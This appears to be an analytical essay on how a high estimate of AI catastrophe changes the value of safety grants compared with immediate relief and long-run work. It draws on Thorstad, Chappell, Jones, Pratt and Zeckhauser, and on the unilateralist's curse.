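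A catastrophe estimate usually covers all the tests humanity must pass, so a funder has to work out the risk of each one. If the overall risk is 99% and there are five equal tests, each carries a risk of about 60%. Cutting the first test's risk by one percentage point then raises the chance of passing all five by only 0.025 points, because humanity will probably fail at least one of the other four. If the overall risk were 20%, the same cut would add 0.84 points. If there were only one test, the cut would add a full point at either level of risk.

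Someone with a 99% estimate who expects five tests should therefore look for work whose benefits last beyond the first test. A safety method that cuts the risk of the first test by a tenth raises the chance of passing all five from 1% to 1.15%. If the method works equally well on every test, the chance rises to 2%. An agreement that ended the danger after the first test would raise it to 40%. A pause that only postpones the same test adds only the years of the pause, unless people use those years to prepare.

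*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, by Arvo Muñoz Morán of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, generalises the models of Ord, Adamczewski and Thorstad to allow for repeated dangers of this kind. It replaces centuries with years, lets the risk follow any path, and lets a reduction last for any length of time. One of the paths contains two "great filters", periods of unusually high risk with safer periods after each. The table gives the value, in years of the world as it is now, of cutting the risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years.

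| Path of the risk | Each year has the same value | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 |
| One time of perils | 0.0089 | 54,600 |
| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 44,100 |
| Exponential decline | 0.0005 | 0.56 |

In this table, a second filter lowers the value of reducing risk now by just under a fifth, though the report's summary gives a loss of about 25%. The loss would be much greater if the second filter were nearly certain to be fatal, because the value of surviving AI falls roughly in proportion to the later risk.

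Growth in value matters far more than the second filter. With one time of perils, moving from constant to cubic growth multiplies the result by about six million. A funder can't use results this sensitive to estimate what a grant is worth, but can use them to see which assumptions produce the astronomical figures.

Muñoz Morán also finds that longer-lasting reductions in risk are worth more, with diminishing returns. If risk and value are constant, extending a reduction from five years to 50 makes it nearly ten times as valuable, while extending it from 500 years to 2,000 increases its value by less than half. Muñoz Morán doubts that effects often last more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and someone else might have done the same thing later.

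### Reasons to expect a safer future

Thorstad considers several reasons to expect a short time of perils and finds them all inconclusive. One is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that several countries contain at least 5% of the world's people. If such a country came to care equally about everyone, it would have at most 20 times as much reason to reduce existential risk, and he thinks the time of perils hypothesis needs a change orders of magnitude larger.

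Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total risk from such natural causes over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all risks together. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine able to take over the Earth.

Thorstad takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) more seriously. As a society grows richer, extra consumption matters less to it and survival matters more, so it should spend a growing share of its resources on safety. Under some conditions, the risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in this model, whereas most pessimists blame new technology. The model also assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way, but countries have an incentive to leave the work to others because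 safety from extinction benefits everyone, no matter who pays for it.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage every other risk. In his August 2022 forum post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, he likewise criticises only arguments that don't appeal to AI. This is reasonable in a paper about existential risk in general, but it leaves out the argument an AI safety funder is most likely to use.

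Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 99% usually believes that AI could become powerful enough to overpower humanity. A system that powerful, if it did what people wanted, might be able to detect engineered diseases and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. This gives some support to the view that risk would be low in later centuries if humanity survived AI. The support is limited because people could also use an obedient system to fight each other.

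One reader of the reply to Thorstad, which is discussed next, made the related point that if the case for safety work depends on AI removing all other risks, funders have to accept more claims, and anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible will be put off. A funder with a very high catastrophe estimate already accepts that superintelligence is possible, but not necessarily that it would make the future safe.

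### Whether a small chance of safety is enough

Several of Thorstad's critics argue that the time of perils hypothesis doesn't have to be probable for reducing existential risk to be very valuable. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to *Three mistakes*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog supposes a 10% chance that lasting safety is possible and, if it is, a 10% chance that nothing else kills humanity before it gets there. Together these assumptions make reducing existential risk 100 times less valuable, which hardly matters if the future might contain 10^52 people.

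The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Rule high stakes in, not out* (2025) that if one credible model implies enormous stakes, even a 1% credence in it makes the expected stakes enormous, unless another model implies equally large stakes in the opposite direction. It is therefore a mistake, he says, to calculate expected value from the likeliest model alone. He accuses Thorstad of this mistake, citing the abstract of the working paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), where Thorstad goes from calling the hypothesis "probably false" to doubting the importance of reducing existential risk.

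Chappell's reply doesn't depend on a high estimate of the present risk. In *X-risk agnosticism*, he leans towards about 1% for this century.

In Thorstad's table, a 10% relative cut in risk is worth 0.1v under the Simple Model. Moving 1% of one's credence to a scenario in which two dangerous centuries are followed by 0.01% risk per century raises this to about 1.7v. If the later risk is 1% per century, the value rises only to about 0.11v. Chappell is right about the logic, but the size of the increase depends on how low risk falls after the dangerous period.

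Even a small credence that the danger will be short also weakens the link between pessimism and a low value of reducing risk now. Suppose a funder is 90% sure that the danger will last five centuries and 10% sure that it will last one, with 0.1% risk per century afterwards in both cases. For this funder, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 4.7v if the risk is 20% per century and 1v if it is 99%. The value falls fivefold, compared with 400-fold for someone certain of five centuries. A 10% relative cut is worth slightly more at the higher risk, about 10v at 99% compared with 9.4v at 20%.

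One reader of Chappell's post objected that people who sound modest about the time of perils must be overconfident about later risk, because giving a very long future a 10% chance means giving extinction in some far-off century almost no chance. The reader later withdrew the objection, reasoning that the risk only has to fall in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of the century. The chance of surviving N centuries is then also about 1/N, and the sum of these chances, which is the expected number of centuries survived, is infinite.

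The withdrawal was probably too quick. The sum grows without limit, but so slowly that over a billion years, or ten million centuries, it reaches only about 17 centuries. If the risk is half as high in every century, the sum reaches about 3,600 centuries. A steadily falling risk therefore leads to an enormous future only if it falls faster than 1/N, if it starts low, or if later centuries are worth much more than this one.

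### Uncertainty about the later risk

In 2024 Matthew Rendall followed a post on *Space settlement and the time of perils* with a wider criticism, *Extinction risk and longtermism*. He mainly criticizes the assumption that extinction risk stays constant. The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century, which Rendall finds plausible, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which he finds much too low.

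Rendall gives several reasons for the discrepancy. Some risks, such as nuclear war, persist as long as people have the weapons. Others come with a transition, such as the arrival of superintelligence. If humanity survives that transition, or if superintelligence turns out to be impossible, the danger may not persist. Rendall puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why he hadn't chosen 0.5% or 50%, Rendall said the estimate was his subjective judgement and that he felt fairly confident 0.5% was too low.

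Another of his reasons applies even if the risk is constant, because nobody knows how high it is. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's figure of 0.1% a year was at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, and nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that the lower figure is right.

The Simple Model gives the same result. If the risk in later centuries is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2% per century, the average risk is 10.1%, and a funder who put that average into V = v/r would get about 10v. The correct method is to average the two values of V, 5v and 500v, which gives about 250v. Uncertainty about later centuries therefore increases the value of a small grant, because the safest possibilities contribute most of the value, whereas uncertainty about the odds of survival this century reduced it in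 the log-odds model.

### Thorstad's answer

Thorstad replied to Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog in December 2025 in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He objects that they assign a substantial probability to a strong claim without giving new evidence for it. He argues that anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, such as one in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and says he would give that future a probability below 10^-100.

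He thinks the time of perils hypothesis produces astronomical values only in versions where existential risk is around 10–20% this century, falls by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stays low for perhaps a million or a billion years. It isn't obvious to him that the probability of all this is anywhere near 1%, or even 10^-15.

He also warns that defenders of longtermism can't keep using this reply indefinitely. If they answer three separate objections by falling back on a 1% credence each time, the expected value falls by a factor of a million.

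Chappell responded that Thorstad had misread him. He said he was explaining how expected value works, and that the 1% was an illustration for readers who already found the hypothesis credible. He also thinks the carols scenario is much less credible than a time of perils. That seems right, if only because people will try to make extinction unlikely and keep it that way, whereas nobody will try to bring about the carols scenario.

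Neither side has shown what the probability is. Chappell's reasoning is valid, but it can't establish the 1% figure. Thorstad's list of conditions is a good reason to doubt the largest figures, though a funder who already believes the risk is high has accepted the first condition. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether humanity has to survive the danger from AI only once and whether other dangers fade afterwards.

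A safety grant can save more lives than the health charity even if the value of the future is far from astronomical. A $1 million grant a thousand times weaker than the one in the running example would lower the probability of catastrophe by one in a billion. On average, it would save 8 people now alive, compared with the health charity's 200. But suppose each century that humanity survives counts as 8 billion lives. If every later century carries a 20% risk, V is worth five centuries and the grant saves 40 lives. If the risk falls to 0.1% straight after this century, V is worth 1,000 centuries and the grant saves 8,000.

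The grant therefore matches the charity if the funder thinks lasting safety of this kind has a 2% chance and otherwise expects 20% risk per century. If the funder otherwise expects 99% risk in every later century, the chance needs to be only slightly higher, at 2.4%. But safety has to begin soon, because if four more centuries at 99% risk come first, the grant saves only about 8 lives, nearly all of them people already alive.

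## What else the money could buy if catastrophe is likely

A high catastrophe estimate also changes how much good a funder could do by spending the money on something other than AI safety. Some alternatives, such as pain relief for dying patients, help people this year, whatever AI does ten years from now. Others do good only if humanity survives, such as research that raises economic growth over the next century, or work on how fairly people will share the wealth that AI creates.

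### Immediate relief and long-run work

Suppose, as in the log-odds model, that a safety grant is worth k × s(1 − s) × V. Let long-run work be worth B if humanity survives and nothing otherwise, so that its expected value is sB. The safety grant's value divided by that of the long-run work is then

k × s(1 − s) × V/(sB) = k(1 − s)V/B

This ratio rises with the risk of catastrophe, 1 − s, until catastrophe is certain, because long-run work loses value faster than safety work does as survival becomes less likely.

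Immediate relief is worth the same amount, C, at any level of risk. The ratio of the value of safety work to the value of relief is then k × s(1 − s)V/C, which is highest at 50% risk and falls to zero as catastrophe becomes certain.

The table applies both formulas to the $1 million safety grant from the running example. It assumes that the same money buys immediate relief worth 200 lives, or long-run work worth 10,000 lives if humanity survives. (The 10,000 makes the long-run work exactly as good as the safety grant at 20% risk.)

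| Catastrophe estimate | Safety grant, lives | Long-run work, lives | Safety ÷ long-run work | Safety ÷ immediate relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,375 | 9,500 | 0.25 | 12 |
| 20% | 8,000 | 8,000 | 1 | 40 |
| 50% | 12,500 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 63 |
| 90% | 4,500 | 1,000 | 4.5 | 23 |
| 99% | 495 | 100 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 99.9% | 50 | 10 | 5 | 0.25 |

A funder whose estimate of catastrophe rises from 20% to 99.9% should value the safety grant 1/160 as much as before. The grant should now seem five times as good as the long-run work the funder used to rate equally, and a quarter as good as immediate relief. So a foundation that supports only long-run causes should move money into safety as it grows more pessimistic, while one that also relieves present suffering should at some point start moving money out.

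If effort removes a fixed share of the risk instead, safety work becomes more valuable relative to both alternatives as the risk rises. At a 99% risk, spending the grant on safety work would save 39,600 lives, 198 times as many as immediate relief and 396 times as many as the long-run work.

Few real charities are purely one type or the other. The health charity in the running example comes close to immediate relief, but a child it saves from malaria this year will face the AI risk too. Suppose that any catastrophe will come in ten years, that the child would otherwise live for 60, and that the average person alive today would have 35 years left once the danger had passed. At 99% risk, the charity's 200 children gain about 2,100 years of life in expectation, instead of the 12,000 they would gain if there were no AI risk. The 495 people saved by the safety grant gain about 17,300. Measured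 in years of life, the grant does about eight times as much good as the charity, compared with 2.5 times when measured in lives. The charity does more good only if the risk is above about 99.9%, or 99.6% if the funder counts lives.

A funder could also invest the money and give it away later, but this too depends on survival. If an investment doubles in ten years, waiting multiplies the expected amount available by 1.6 when the risk of catastrophe over that time is 20%, and by 0.2 when the risk is 90%. A pessimist therefore has a strong reason to spend soon, on safety or anything else, unless waiting would reveal a much better use.

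### A 60% estimate against a 1% estimate

In an online discussion about preparing for advanced AI, two people disagreed about how much a high estimate of the chance of AI takeover should shift priority away from other work, such as preparing institutions for rapid technological change. One of them compared person A, who puts the chance of takeover at 60%, with person B, who puts it at 1%. If both kinds of work are equally tractable and neglected, A should think work against takeover is 60 times as important as B does. The other work helps only if there is no takeover, so A should think it is 40/99, or about 0.4, times as important as B does.

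A's pessimism reduces the other work's value by only 60%. Most of the disagreement is about takeover work, and it comes from holding tractability constant. Together, these effects make the value of takeover work relative to the other work about 150 times as high for A as for B. In the log-odds model, A considers takeover work only 24 times as important as B does, which reduces the 150-fold difference to 60-fold.

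In the log-odds model, someone whose estimate is 99% values a small takeover grant as much as B does. But they value the other work 99 times less than B does, so the value of takeover work relative to the other work is 99 times higher for them.

The other person in the exchange put the chance of takeover at about 90%, and argued that even this comparison was too favorable to the other work. In their view, the only way to avoid takeover is not to build superintelligence, and much of the other work assumes that humans will have superintelligence under control. If that is right, B in the formula is close to zero for such work even when humanity survives. Suppose a 10% chance of survival is made up of an 8% chance of a halt and a 2% chance of safe superintelligence. Work on sharing the benefits of superintelligence then helps in only 2% of worlds, while better methods for negotiating treaties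 could help in all 10%. A pessimistic funder should ask long-run applicants whether their work depends on a halt or on safe superintelligence.

### Survival and flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill argues for long-run work in his essay series *Better Futures* (2025). The expected value of the future is the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future will be if it does, which MacAskill calls flourishing. He thinks humanity has much more room to improve on flourishing than on survival.

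Let q be the value of a surviving future as a fraction of the best one humanity could achieve, so that the expected value is sq. MacAskill uses an 80% chance of survival as an example. If q is 10%, the future is worth 0.08. Removing all risk to survival would raise that to 0.10, while making the future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 0.80. The second gain is 36 times as large. In general, the ratio of the two gains is

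s(1 − q)/(q(1 − s))

which is the odds of survival divided by q/(1 − q). At a 99% catastrophe estimate, the order reverses. Removing the risk would add 0.099 and perfecting the future would add only 0.009, so survival is the larger problem by a factor of 11. (These figures compare whole problems and leave out how much a grant could do about either.)

One reader objected that it is wildly optimistic to treat the chance of survival as close to its maximum. They argued that estimates of disaster below 10% don't hold up under detailed examination, and that people become more pessimistic the longer they study alignment. Another participant replied that people who already find AI dangerous are more likely to enter the field, and that those who reject the arguments have less reason to promote their views. This makes the pattern weak evidence about the risk, if the pattern exists at all.

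Even if the first reader is right about the risk, the objection does little to weaken MacAskill's argument. His example already assumes a 20% risk, and the argument needs only s to be greater than q. With q at 10%, flourishing remains the larger problem as long as the reader's estimate of catastrophe is below 90%.

The choice of q matters more. The same reader said they value any future with some flourishing and little suffering vastly more than one with no conscious beings. Someone with that view might put q at 80% for the kind of future they expect. Survival would then be as large a problem as flourishing, even at 20% risk.

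The reader also thought that both survival and flourishing would depend mainly on aligning advanced AI. If so, a funder can't divide grants neatly between the two. Suppose a safety project raises survival from 80% to 81% and q from 10% to 10.5%. The future's expected value rises from 0.08 to about 0.085, and about four-fifths of the gain comes from the better future. A funder who counts only the lives saved from catastrophe would miss most of this project's value.

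### "Dead anyway"

Economists have similarly studied how much a person should pay to reduce their own risk of dying when that risk is already high. In *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) found that a rational person may pay more for the same reduction when the risk is higher. They called this the dead-anyway effect.

Let p be the risk of death. For a small cut r in that risk, their model implies that a person will pay about

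r × (U_alive − U_dead)/(p × u_dead + (1 − p) × u_alive)

where U is the person's utility in each state and u is what an extra dollar adds to it. Most people value a dollar more if they are alive to spend it, so the bottom line shrinks as p rises. The person gives up less by paying, because they will probably be dead anyway.

Suppose that someone playing Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun has $60,000 and no heirs, and that their utility if they live is proportional to the money they have left. If the gun holds one bullet, they should pay up to $10,000 to remove it, since a certainty of living with $50,000 is as good as a five-in-six chance of living with $60,000. If it holds four bullets, they should pay up to $20,000 to remove one, even though the chance of survival rises by one-sixth in both cases. Pratt and Zeckhauser point out that most people intuitively value removing the only bullet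 more than removing one of four.

Large payments create an opposing effect, because each further dollar hurts more as people pay more and become poorer. In a numerical example, Pratt and Zeckhauser calculate how much a group with a fixed number of expected deaths would pay in total to reduce its risk. If a programme cuts the risk by a tenth, the group would pay more when the risk falls on a few people, because the dead-anyway effect dominates. If it cuts the risk by a quarter, the group would pay more when everyone shares the risk.

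When taxpayers are paying, society shouldn't value money as little as a dying patient does. The patient's savings may be nearly worthless to them, but the same money in public hands could still save others. Hammitt and Treich (2007) note in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* that spending has a low private cost for people at high risk, but not a low social cost. Pratt and Zeckhauser would therefore adjust willingness to pay to remove this effect before using it to guide public spending.

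Extinction weakens this objection because it would leave no other people for the money to help later. As the risk rises, the long-run uses of everyone's money lose value, much as the patient's savings do, so safety work becomes more valuable relative to other long-run work. The objection still applies to money that could relieve suffering today. A philanthropist who treats money as nearly worthless because the world is probably ending overlooks the people it could help now, just as a health service that spends without limit on dying patients overlooks the other patients it could treat.

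*The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002), a working paper by Friedrich Breyer and Stefan Felder, points out that the original explanation assumes people can't buy annuities or life insurance. These contracts let people move money between the outcome in which they live and the one in which they die. Nobody could collect on insurance against human extinction, but a pessimist can borrow from an optimist and repay only if both survive. A funder with a very high estimate might use such loans to pay for more safety work now.

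### "Why bother"

A second risk can make removing the first less valuable. Suppose someone has a 20% chance of dying this month from an infection, and treatment would remove the risk. If they are otherwise healthy, treatment adds 20 percentage points to their chance of a long life. If they also have a tumour with a 90% chance of killing them next year, it adds only 2 points. With the tumour, they may prefer to spend the money on making their final year better.

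*The Effect of Health Status on Willingness to Pay* (DeShazo and Cameron, 2024) calls this the "why bother" effect and credits the analysis to *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, 2001). Eeckhoudt and Hammitt find that, under reasonable assumptions about how people value money in life and as a bequest, other risks of death lower what a person will pay to reduce a given risk. This effect, which is the personal version of the product formula for competing risks, can be substantial when the other risks are large but is negligible when they are small.

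Survey answers fit this pattern. DeShazo and Cameron asked a nationally representative sample of more than 1,600 people to choose among programmes that would reduce their risks from major illnesses. People wanted a programme less if they thought their risk from other illnesses was high. Those who had already had the illness a programme targeted could want that programme more than three times as much as others did. The choices were hypothetical, and some respondents may have been saving their money for the illness that worried them most.

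Whether a second risk lowers willingness to pay depends on when the person could otherwise enjoy the money. Return to the roulette player, with wealth w, and add a second risk b that strikes before they can spend anything. The most they should pay, m, to cut the first risk from p to p − r satisfies

(1 − p + r)(1 − b)(w − m) = (1 − p)(1 − b)w

The second risk lowers the value of surviving the gun and the value of keeping the money by the same proportion, so the factor (1 − b) cancels and the second risk makes no difference. The patient with the tumour is different because they can enjoy the money before the tumour kills them.

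The same reasoning applies to other catastrophes. If a pandemic has a 50% chance of ending humanity whatever happens with AI, that halves the value of both AI safety grants and other long-run work, such as economic growth, so their ranking doesn't change. It doesn't halve the value of relieving pain this year. The pandemic risk is therefore a reason to choose immediate relief over AI safety, but not to choose economic growth over AI safety.

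### How much a society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones compares safety spending with ordinary consumption. He imagines a typical person who can consume their income now or spend part of it to reduce a single extinction risk at the end of the period. Consumption is an immediate payoff because people enjoy it before the danger arrives.

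If people spend x, the remaining risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the default risk, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. People should spend until the last dollar adds as much through a greater chance of survival as it would through consumption. At that point,

share spent/share consumed = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

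Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of average consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, multiplying the two by 180 gives 1.8%, so it could be best to spend nearly 2% of income on reducing the risk.

Jones then solves the full model. In his baseline, the risk is 1%, the danger arrives in ten years, spending can remove at most half the risk, and spending one year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that removable part. The table gives the optimal spending each year.

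| Assumption | Optimal share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Default risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Default risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| At most 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| Up to 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Optimal spending rises with the risk. It also rises with the effectiveness of spending at first, because much of the money is wasted when spending does little. It falls once spending is very effective, because a smaller amount then removes most of the removable risk and people can keep the rest of their money.

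Jones also ran 10 million simulations with uncertain inputs and a default risk between zero and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was too low or too hard to reduce. With risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of runs with no spending fell to about an eighth.

These percentages look too high given the value the paper puts on a life. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income. In the baseline, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The paper values a life at 180 years' consumption, so this reduction is worth only 0.6 years' consumption. The March 2025 draft appears to count the effect of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. If we count the cost of all ten years, the first three results in the table apply to risks ten times as high: 8.3% of GDP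 is optimal at a 5% risk, 15.8% at 10%, and 23.2% at 20%. At a 1% risk, the optimal spending is zero unless people also care about future generations.

Jones told Gilson (2026) that nobody needs to believe in a 90% risk before acting, because a 1% risk already justifies economically large measures. The corrected model supports such measures for risks of several percent, but not for a 1% risk on selfish grounds alone.

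Jones doesn't consider risks above 10%. Extending the corrected model gives an optimum of about 33% of GDP at 50% risk and 39% at 99%. The optimum keeps rising because the model assumes that the same spending removes the same fraction of any risk, which leaves out the possibility that near-certain catastrophe is harder to prevent. A user can account for that possibility by lowering φ, since δ₀ and φ affect optimal spending only through their product. For example, optimal spending stays the same if the risk is five times as high but spending can remove only a fifth as large a share of it.

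A safety grant could also be an excellent use of taxes and still do much less good than the same money given to the best charity a foundation could support. Jones compares national spending on safety with consumption by people in a rich country, so safety spending passes his test if it saves lives for less than about $10 million each. The health charity in the running example saves a life for $5,000.

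### Whether the exact estimate matters

In September 2022, the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered large prizes for arguments that would significantly change its views on AI. It estimated a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AI matching human abilities arrived by 2070. An argument could win a prize by moving that estimate below 7% or above 35%, because the fund thought a change of that size would matter to its spending. The fund closed after FTX collapsed that November.

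The log-odds and fixed-share models both support thresholds like these. In either model, a small safety grant is worth about half as much at a 7% risk as at 15%, and about twice as much at 35%. The models give different results at higher estimates. If an entrant had persuaded the fund that the risk was 85%, the grant would have been worth the same as at 15% in the log-odds model, but almost six times as much in the fixed-share model.

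*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* takes the opposite view from the fund's. It argues that a 1% chance of catastrophe is enough to make AI the most important existential risk, and that finding the exact figure between 1% and 99% would hardly change anyone's priorities. It challenges readers to name a project they would fund at 90–99% but not at 1–10%, or the reverse.

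A reader who works on prioritization strongly disagreed, saying they would rather have credible estimates than billions of dollars for risk reduction. They said such estimates help to set budgets across causes and can determine whether an action does good or harm. Suppose a government can delay an AI system for more testing. The delay would cut the risk of an accidental catastrophe by a tenth, but add 3 percentage points to the risk that a hostile rival builds such a system first and does equal damage. The delay does more harm than good if the accident risk is 10%, because it removes 1 point of that risk, but it is worthwhile if the accident risk is 50%, because it removes 5 points.

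The post's defence in the comments is wrong that cutting the risk from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90% both make the future ten times as valuable in expectation. Each cut adds 9 percentage points to the chance of survival, so a funder should value the two equally. But the first raises the expected value of the future by only a tenth, while the second multiplies it by ten. This affects the comparison with long-run work, which becomes ten times as valuable after the second cut but hardly changes in value after the first.

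The post is nearly right for a funder choosing between the running example's safety grant and immediate relief. In the log-odds model, the safety grant does more good at any estimate from about 0.4% to 99.6%, so a more precise estimate within that range wouldn't change the decision. But the post is wrong when the alternative is long-run work, because the value of safety work relative to long-run work rises 99-fold as the estimate goes from 1% to 99%. In the example, the better choice switches from long-run work to safety at 20%, which is close to many researchers' actual estimates.

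## How a grantee's estimate changes the projects they choose

Two researchers given the same $1 million may spend it very differently if one expects catastrophe and the other expects survival. A funder can judge either project using its own probabilities, but it can only choose among the projects people propose.

### How much harm a long shot may risk

Let p be the catastrophe estimate. Suppose that a long shot has probability a of saving a world that was heading for catastrophe, and probability b of ruining one that was heading for survival. Its marginal reduction is

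Δ = pa − (1 − p)b

which is above zero only if

b/a < p/(1 − p)

The right-hand side is the odds of catastrophe, and it rises very steeply as p approaches 100%.

| Catastrophe estimate | Largest acceptable b/a |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

A grantee who estimates a 20% chance of AI catastrophe would find a long shot worth trying only if it is more than four times as likely to save a doomed world as to ruin a safe one. A grantee who estimates 99% would accept a project up to 99 times as likely to ruin a safe world as to save a doomed one, because they think the world is very unlikely to be safe.

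If b is ten times a, a grantee who puts the risk at 95% expects a gain of 0.95a − 0.05 × 10a = 0.45a. A funder who puts it at 20% expects a loss of 0.8 × 10a − 0.2a = 7.8a. If a is one in a million, the grantee thinks the project will save 3,600 lives on average, while the funder thinks it will cause 62,400 deaths on average, even though they may agree completely about what the project does.

Even at 57.5%, halfway between the funder's and grantee's estimates, the project has an expected loss of about 3.7a. It breaks even only at about 91%, so the funder should turn it down unless the grantee can change the funder's mind about the risk.

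The funder and grantee might still agree on a conditional version of the project. Suppose the grantee will go ahead only after a warning sign that appears in 80% of doomed worlds and 1% of safe ones. The funder then expects a gain of 0.2 × 0.8a − 0.8 × 0.01 × 10a = 0.08a, and the grantee expects 0.755a. Both do better than they would with the unconditional project. This works only if the sign appears early enough to act on. Anthropic worries that the worst worlds may look like the best ones until late, which is a reason to doubt that it will.

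### Why a losing side prefers variance

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* describes a losing card player, who gains little by limiting the damage because a narrow loss still counts as a loss. A player who is far ahead has reason to avoid risky plays.

The logistic curve produces the same preferences because it bends upwards when the chance of survival is below 50% and downwards when it is above. The table shows a drastic project that is equally likely to multiply or divide the odds of survival by ten. The last column shows the highest chance of backfiring at which the project would still break even.

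| Survival probability now | If it helps | If it backfires | Average | Break-even chance of backfiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | 0.1% | 4.6% | 90% |
| 20% | 71.4% | 2.4% | 36.9% | 75% |
| 50% | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 97.6% | 28.6% | 63.1% | 25% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 90.8% | 95.4% | 10% |

Someone who thinks humanity has a 1% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe should welcome this gamble, because it more than quadruples that chance on average. If they put the chance at 80%, they should refuse, because the gamble would lower it by an average of 17 percentage points.

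The preference disappears when the effects are small. A small step in log-odds changes the probability of survival by about the same amount in either direction, so a project that shifts the odds slightly, and is more likely to help than to harm, has positive expected value at every estimate. "Small" refers to the size of the effect if it happens, so a cheap project with a one in a million chance of determining humanity's fate is still drastic.

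A pessimistic grantee's willingness to take risks also depends on catastrophe being the worst possible outcome. If a botched project could leave people alive and suffering for a very long time, even a grantee with a 99% estimate has a lot to lose.

### When anyone can act alone

Refusing to fund a long shot doesn't stop it if somebody else will pay for it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse situations in which each member of a group can act without the others in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Even if every member wants what is best for all and nobody's judgement is biased, the group will act too often, because it takes only one member who overestimates the benefits.

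If each of N people has an independent chance q of mistaking a harmful initiative for a good one, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − q)^N

In one example, the true value of the initiative is −1, and the error in each person's estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single person mistakenly acts about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

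They give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

Disagreement about P(doom) causes some of these errors. Suppose that 20 people could each start the long shot with b = 10a, and that each independently has a 5% chance of putting P(doom) above 91%. The chance that at least one of them will think it worth doing is then 64%, even if the typical person in the group correctly puts the risk at 20%.

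Bostrom and colleagues derive a remedy for rational agents: each should ask what the initiative would be worth if their own estimate were the most favourable in the group. If initiatives are worth nothing on average, and their true values and the errors in people's estimates both have a standard deviation of 1, each person in a group of two should act only when their estimate exceeds 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold is 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people often overlook this remedy and wrongly treat the curse as afflicting any group of agents, however well they reason.

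Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less. A foundation considering a risky project should likewise find out who has already turned it down, and why. If ten funders refused because of the downside, that is strong evidence against funding it, unless nine of them were copying the first.

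Foundations could also agree to support such projects only when most foundations approve. Majority voting came close to the best possible result in the paper's five-person example. But when projects are harmless, a majority may reject good but unusual research that one enthusiastic donor would have funded, so the rule makes sense only for projects with a serious downside.

The curse also works in reverse when a single refusal can block something good. If a halt to AI development needs the consent of five powers, the least worried government can block it for everyone. If each power independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, there is only a 33% chance that all five will.

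*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support a general rule against acting alone, and quotes Bostrom and his co-authors conceding this. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the pressure to conform may once have been so strong that a bias towards acting alone usefully corrected for it.

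The objection is weaker for projects that could cause extinction. Any historical record we can consult includes only mistakes that humanity survived, such as the introduction of rabbits to Australia. A good record for mavericks so far is therefore weak evidence about gambles that could kill everyone.

### Whether pessimists do take long shots

The best-known pessimists argue against desperate measures. In his post on dying with dignity, Yudkowsky warned that schemes justified by "we're all doomed anyway" usually do active harm. He also thinks that a plan that looks 40% likely to work in a complicated and untested field has essentially no chance of working.

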